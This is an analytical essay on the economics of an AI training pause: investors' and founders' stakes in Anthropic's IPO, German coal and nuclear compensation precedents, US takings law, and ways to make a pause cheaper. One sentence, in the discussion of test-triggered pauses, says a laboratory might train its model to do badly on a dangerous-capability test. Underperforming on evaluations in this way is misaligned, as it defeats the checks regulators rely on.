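American officials have cited economic growth to argue for AI, but rarely to argue against a safety pause. In November 2025 Sacks, then still in office, said that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". According to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025), he then had to deny wanting the government to rescue AI companies. He was discussing a loss of investment in general, and his opposition to a rescue suggests that he cared more about growth than about shareholders.

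Sacks came closer to making the argument in May 2026, two months after leaving office. Fortune (2026) reports that he said stopping AI progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" because AI had accounted for 75% of economic growth in the first quarter. But 75% is a share of growth, so if the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year and AI's contribution fell to zero, it would still grow by 0.5%. A fall in AI investment would do more damage, but a training pause would let companies keep building data centres for inference.

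Falling share prices would also reduce spending. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, estimates that a $10tn loss on shares would lower consumer spending by about $200bn, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks this probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Housing losses reduce spending at least twice as much per dollar, and housing made up half of the wealth households lost in the 2008 crisis.

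In September 2026, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown, mainly because of rivalry with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he also denied the danger and blamed "negative forces" for predictions of it. He made the "negative forces" remark on Sunday 13 September, the day before chip shares fell, so he was not reacting to stock market losses, though he may have expected them.

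Trump mentioned the companies' finances once, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But he was questioning the company heads' judgement rather than defending their shareholders.

As long as a pause would bind only American companies, rivalry with China and concern for wealth are both reasons to oppose it. If China offered to pause too, with checks that both sides trusted, the fear of falling behind would be a much weaker reason to refuse, but shareholders would still lose the growth they had paid for.

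Export controls are a partial substitute for that test. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, although this costs Nvidia revenue, so rivalry with China has sometimes outweighed shareholders' interests. Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI also appeals to rivalry, saying that global dominance in AI requires companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026).

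### Governments that accept losses

Hundreds of American municipalities have banned new data centres, even though the companies that build them are among the most valuable in the world. Most of a data centre's owners live far from the residents who have to live next to it. Each ban also destroys little wealth, because the company can usually build in another town. A national government would find it harder to impose a pause, because many of its voters would lose money and companies could not avoid the rule by moving to the next county.

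Governments have also destroyed very large amounts of wealth on purpose. Colgan and colleagues give the example of the abolition of slavery, which wiped out the monetary value that owners assigned to the people they held. The British Parliament compensated the owners. In the United States, bargaining failed and the dispute led to a civil war. Colgan and colleagues call this "only an analogy", but it shows that owners with a great deal to lose can delay a change for a long time and still be defeated. It also suggests that the size of the loss does not predict the outcome well without knowing how strongly other people object to the asset and whether the owners can expect payment.

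### Amodei's pledge

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times. The training delay that Anthropic announced eleven days later fits the pledge, but it is weak evidence that the company would keep it under pressure, because such a short delay costs shareholders little.

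The prospectus is more cautious about slowing down alone. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic could still hold back a model it considers unsafe while refusing to delay a safe one as OpenAI catches up or moves ahead. A general slowdown would probably cost shareholders more than holding back an unsafe model, because nobody could say in advance when it would end.

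On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter by the commentator itbb, notes that Anthropic raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn in the same month. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, and Kaplan's reason is plausible even if they didn't.

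Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, even though it had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports. Amodei repeated the call in September, when a bad reaction could have lowered the share price or delayed the sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* (2026) reports that at least one large investor supported him. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, wrote that "the market knows how to price risk".

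Critics see the warnings as advertising for powerful products, so these calls are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they seem. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released what it called its most powerful model yet.

Companies' reactions to a rule that bound every laboratory would help to show whether competition or wealth matters more to them. A company that only feared its competitors should welcome the rule, while one that mainly wanted to protect its growth should oppose it. In June, Anthropic said a slowdown might be good if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Amodei has since called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so fear of competitors can't be his only reason for opposing one.

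### Who could force Anthropic to continue?

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic has five kinds of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
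| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body whose trustees are meant to ensure that Anthropic serves more than its shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who bought shares at $83 had therefore been warned that a costly pause was possible.

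The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust. The founders added their special share in a later draft. The change protects them from investors but weakens the trust. thezvi notes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, so whether to pause ultimately depends on the founders. If they can't agree among themselves, their special share is voted in the same proportions as everyone else's, so public investors could regain influence.

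The founders own a lot of the wealth at risk. The amended prospectus lists about 1.7bn shares for the seven of them, including some options and some shares that Amodei only votes on behalf of others. These holdings make up roughly 9% of the fully diluted total and were worth about $141bn at the offer price, or $20bn per founder. But personal need seems an unlikely reason to keep training. If the shares lost 69%, as McCluskey's model predicts for frontier laboratories, each founder would still have about $6bn. Each would have more than $1bn left after giving 80% of their shares to charity, as they have pledged, though a founder who cares about those charities would still mind the loss.

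Employees could put more pressure on the company than investors could. The options and restricted shares in the prospectus summary were worth about $230bn at the offer price, and Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Founders and former staff may hold some of these shares, but the average employee could still have tens of millions of dollars at stake. If Anthropic paused alone, researchers could move to a competitor whose shares were still rising. They would have less reason to leave if the pause bound every lab.

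The employees' votes may make wealth less of an obstacle to restraint. Class E shares go almost entirely to employees who have pledged ordinary shares to charity, in proportion to the amount pledged. The employees with the most say in a dispute with the trust would therefore be those who had already given up part of their wealth.

### Founders or savers?

The founders' shares amount to only 0.7% of the $20tn that investors would lose in McCluskey's scenario. Most of the rest belongs to people who own shares through pension and index funds. Their money is mainly in Nvidia and the hyperscalers. They own little of Anthropic directly so far, because the company sold only about 5% of its fully diluted shares when it listed.

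Governments are more likely to worry about these savers than about seven founders. The founders can refuse to pause their own company but can't veto a law. Legislators depend on voters, many of whom would notice a 28% fall in their retirement savings. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," Sacks said in May. His argument appeals to structural power, which works without lobbying by small shareholders. Companies such as Nvidia could also lobby in the savers' name, which would sound better than defending their own profits.

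But people who own a little of everything also have a reason to support restraint. In 2017, investors with $22tn of assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement, because climate change threatened their other investments. A serious AI accident could similarly threaten the other companies in an index fund. It could also hurt AI shares. Anthropic's prospectus warns that an incident at any laboratory could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Savers would probably accept a loss from a pause only if they thought such an accident was likely, and most of the investors quoted in September did not seem to think so.

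Wealth at risk explains Nvidia's opposition fairly well. It explains the laboratories' behaviour less well, because their heads asked for a slowdown that could have cost them billions. Its effect on governments is harder to judge. Trump's stated reasons were mostly about China, and the superintelligence bill never got far enough to make members of Congress choose between a pause and their voters' savings.

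## What could make restraint cheaper for investors?

If investors' losses make a pause harder to impose, a government could compensate investors for some of those losses or design the pause to reduce them. Germany has agreed to pay up to €6.8bn to companies that had to close nuclear and lignite (soft brown coal) plants early. Its experience shows how hard it is to decide which lost profits deserve compensation.

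### What Germany paid for

| Company | Plants | Payment | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RWE | Lignite, mostly by 2030 | €2.6bn | Negotiated sum, later compared with lost profits |
| LEAG | Lignite, by 2038 | up to €1.75bn | €1.2bn for fixed costs, the rest only for confirmed lost profits |
| Vattenfall | Nuclear | €1.43bn | Electricity it could no longer generate and wasted investment |
| RWE | Nuclear | €0.88bn | Same |
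| EnBW and E.ON | Nuclear | €0.12bn | Same |

RWE's lignite payment needed approval under European Union rules on state aid. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), Germany first justified the payment with a calculation that assumed lignite plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. The European Commission doubted that assumption and questioned whether a 7.5% discount rate was high enough for such uncertain profits.

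Germany then submitted a narrower calculation that used prices from the futures market, where traders fix prices for later delivery, for electricity and carbon permits, and counted no profits after 2026. On this basis, the profits eight plants would have earned had a present value of €2.2bn. The compensation had a present value of only €1.7bn, because RWE would receive it in instalments until 2029.

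The reasons for the €2.6bn payment changed, but the amount stayed the same even when Germany brought forward the closure of three large plants from 2038 to 2030. Electricity prices had meanwhile risen from an average of €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, which made closing plants look much more expensive. CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, thinks Germany overpaid lignite owners. Germany was more cautious in its deal with LEAG, in which up to €550m depends on confirmation that the company's plants would have remained viable after their closure dates, according to European Newsroom.

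The nuclear payments followed a decade of lawsuits. In 2002 Germany had given each plant an amount of electricity that it could generate before closing. In December 2010 parliament added enough for another 12 years on average, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 it cancelled the addition and set fixed closure dates. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the state owed nothing for cancelling the extension. But it had to compensate companies for investments they had made in reliance on the extension, and two of them for electricity from the 2002 allowance that they could no longer generate. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that the companies and the government settled in 2021, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour for the lost electricity.

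By the same reasoning, AI companies would have a better claim for equipment they had already bought than for growth they expected. They could object that the nuclear extension was a political gift that lasted only a few months, whereas their growth would come from their own research. But the court also said that the constitution generally doesn't protect market opportunities from changes in regulation.

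A government could afford to cover only a company's existing commitments, but this would do little for shareholders. In the earlier example of a pause that froze Anthropic's revenue, its largest computing contracts would cost about $11bn a year more than it could pay from sales, even after it cancelled the SpaceXAI deal. Covering that gap for two years would take $22bn. If Anthropic's shares fell 69% from the offer price, as McCluskey's model predicts for frontier laboratories, shareholders would lose about $1tn, so the government's payment would be equal to only about 2% of their loss.

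### Does American law protect expected profit?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule that restricts how owners use their property can also count as a taking, but FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* notes that the Supreme Court has no set formula for deciding when it does.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Cent. Transp. Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, and the Court found no taking. Courts applying the case consider how much a rule costs the owner, whether it upsets the expectations behind a specific investment, and what kind of government action it is.

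A training pause resembles the refusal to allow the tower, because a laboratory could keep selling its existing models but could not build the next one. Its lawyers would probably emphasise the money it had raised to build that model. Wade's *Temporary Takings, Tahoe Sierra, and the Denominator Problem* (2013) argues that the Court meant to measure a loss by its effect on the owner's investment. On that view, a laboratory would have a stronger claim for spending it couldn't recover than for growth it had hoped for.

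Safety rules can also lead to claims for compensation. In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States*, an egg producer sued after the government restricted its sales because of salmonella. A trial court awarded compensation in 2003, but an appeals court vacated the award because the trial court had misapplied the Penn Central test for regulatory takings. American courts have generally been reluctant to award compensation for lost profits.

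If a court did find a taking, compensation could be large. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* reproduces a ruling that bases compensation on the owner's loss, judged by market value. The property taken would be the company's chips and models, not its shareholders' shares, so compensation could be far below the fall in the share price. But a model's market value would include some expected profit, because buyers would base their offers on it.

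Full compensation could also pay investors for a risk that had already lowered the price they paid. In the earlier example, investors saw a 50% chance of a pause, so they paid $85bn for a company that would be worth $100bn without a pause and $70bn with one. If a pause happened and the government paid the company the full $30bn difference, the company would be worth $100bn and the investors would gain $15bn.

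### What happens when investors expect compensation

If those investors were certain of full compensation, they would pay $100bn from the start and could ignore the risk of a pause. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) found signs of this in Germany. In March 2015 the economics ministry proposed a levy on the emissions of older power plants, which would have reduced RWE's profits by up to 18% in the paper's model. Trading in electricity futures jumped at the news, so the proposal seems to have been a surprise, but the shares of RWE and E.ON hardly moved. They didn't react either when the government replaced the levy with payments for taking plants out of service.

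The shares fell only when it emerged that the payments might break state-aid rules. In the five trading days around the European Commission's announcement in September 2015, RWE's shares fell 15% more than the market's movement explained, and E.ON's fell 22% more. A study published that week could also have lowered the shares, because it suggested that nuclear operators had set aside too little for closing their plants. But shares in EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants affected by the proposal, did not fall significantly. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that investors had expected compensation all along.

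The minister had not consulted his coalition partner, so investors may instead have thought that the levy would never pass. The threat to the payments could then have hurt the shares by making the levy more likely again. With only two affected companies, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

The study measured share prices, not investment, but economists have long worried that guaranteed compensation leads owners to build too much. The Harvard teaching notes *legal theory* describe this objection as widely accepted. Suppose a data centre costs $10bn and will be worth $12bn without a pause or $4bn with one. With a 40% chance of a pause, it is worth $8.8bn on average, so a sensible company won't build it. If the government promises to cover the $8bn loss from a pause, the company is sure of $12bn and will build. The promise costs taxpayers $3.2bn on average and adds computing capacity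 that a pause would leave idle.

A cut-off date would limit compensation. Germany's constitutional court protected nuclear investments made in reliance on the extension of reactor lifetimes only until 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium, five days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident. For hard coal, Germany planned auctions from 2020 to 2026 in which owners could bid for payments to close early. Plants still open after that must close between 2027 and 2038 without compensation. A government could similarly pay AI companies that gave up training capacity in the first year of a pause and offer nothing to those that waited.

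Such a deadline works only if companies believe the government will enforce it. Sen and von Schickfus call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because once investors expect compensation, a government may have to pay it to avoid a larger shock. The levy's history would have encouraged that expectation. Von Schickfus writes that lobby groups and politicians from the coalition partner pressed the government to turn the levy into a compensation scheme.

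### A cheaper kind of pause

A government can also reduce the losses without paying anyone. The simplest way is to limit training but not inference. This protects most equipment, helps laboratories honour their contracts and preserves the growth that comes from wider use of existing models.

A pause limited to training would still leave safety risks, because existing models can cause harm and laboratories can use them for research. Anthropic's business plan already relies on Claude helping to produce its successor. If researchers improved their algorithms during a two-year training pause while companies kept buying chips, capabilities could jump when it ended, and the pause would delay dangerous systems by less than two years.

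Advance notice of a pause protects equipment much better than it protects expected growth, because chips last only a few years and companies can sign shorter contracts once they have notice. If growth stopped for good after two years' notice, the fast-growing company in the earlier example would still lose 80% of its value, compared with 88% without notice. Notice also gives laboratories a reason to rush training runs before the deadline. A government could reduce this danger by immediately banning runs larger than any so far and giving notice only of stricter limits.

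A government could announce the conditions that would trigger a pause, such as a certain result in a test for dangerous capabilities, instead of a date. Investors could then judge which companies were at risk, and a laboratory that stayed well below the threshold would lose little. But a laboratory close to the threshold would have a reason to avoid the test or to train its model to do badly.

Phasing in a limit would help chip suppliers most. The table compares an immediate halt to expansion with a limit that tightens over four years. It uses the earlier example of customers who own 100 units of equipment, bought 38 of them last year, and replace each unit after five years.

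| Year | Units bought after an immediate halt | Growth allowed under the phased limit | Units bought under the phased limit | Total equipment under the phased limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 30% | 38 | 130 |
| 2 | 11 | 20% | 37 | 156 |
| 3 | 17 | 10% | 33 | 172 |
| 4 | 26 | 0% | 26 | 172 |
| 5 | 38 | 0% | 38 | 172 |

With the phased limit, the supplier's sales never fall more than a third below last year's level, compared with 80% after an immediate halt. But customers end up with 72% more equipment, which would make it easier to train a very large model if the limit later failed.

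Governments can tighten or loosen phased limits after setting them. Germany brought forward the closure of RWE's three largest coal plants, but kept two others open for at least another 15 months during the energy crisis. AI companies would probably lobby for extensions too, and investors who expected them to succeed would give less weight to a schedule of limits.

### Contracts that allow for a pause

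A pause clause in a computing contract would specify in advance who bears the loss. If a laboratory owes a cloud company $10bn a year for five years, and a government orders a two-year pause at the start, the payments due during the pause are worth $17.4bn at a 10% discount rate.

| What the contract provides | Laboratory's loss | Cloud company's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory pays and leaves the capacity idle | $17.4bn | None |
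| Laboratory skips two years of payments | None | $17.4bn |
| All payments move back two years | None | $6.6bn |
| Laboratory pays and resells the capacity at 60% of the price | $6.9bn | None |

The cloud company could reduce its loss in the second and third cases by renting the capacity to someone else. But if a pause applied to every laboratory, many of them would try to offload training capacity at the same time, so the resale price could fall well below 60%.

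Pause clauses could keep a laboratory solvent and make it less opposed to a pause. But they move losses to suppliers, who would charge more for the risk or resist the pause. A hyperscaler could bear that risk more easily than a specialist cloud firm whose lenders rely on its customers' payments. A clause that applied only to government-ordered pauses would make a mandatory pause cheaper for a laboratory than a voluntary one.

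None of the reported exit terms in Anthropic's five largest computing contracts specifically mentions a government-ordered pause. The SpaceXAI deal comes closest to covering one, because Anthropic can cancel it at short notice from early 2027. In the other contracts, general clauses about changes in the law or events beyond the parties' control might apply to a pause, depending on their wording.

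### Disclosure and stress tests

Climate policy offers a model for getting investors to consider such losses early. After central banks warned that mispriced fossil-fuel assets could threaten financial stability, the G20 governments arranged for an international task force to improve what companies disclose about climate risks. An AI company could similarly report how its revenue, contracts and debts would change under several kinds of pause.

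Central banks have also asked banks to estimate their losses under climate scenarios. A similar test for AI could start with the specialist firm that owes $70bn on $100bn of equipment. If a pause cut the equipment's value by 40%, to $60bn, lenders could lose $10bn. The scenarios should include both a quick return to normal growth and lasting restrictions, because in McCluskey's model what happens after the pause matters more than how long it lasts. It is unclear whether any regulator has run such a test. The IMF's AI scenario is a possible starting point, but it assumes disappointing profits or productivity rather than a legal limit on training.

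Pricing in a possible pause early would spread the loss over time, though it would not eliminate it. It would also give companies less reason to borrow for equipment they might not be able to use. If share prices had already fallen because a pause seemed likely, fewer investors who had borrowed money would have to sell at once when the pause was announced.

A stress test estimates how much investors would lose in a pause, but not how likely the pause is. An investor who sees a 2% chance of losing 60% will pay only about 1% less, however detailed the disclosure. Sen and von Schickfus therefore urge governments to commit early and credibly to a policy, including whether they will pay compensation. For AI, a law with fixed dates and compensation rules would probably influence prices more than a new report, but legislators would have to pass it while investors still had the most to lose. Publishing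 stress-test results could make passing the law harder, since opponents of a pause could quote the estimated losses.
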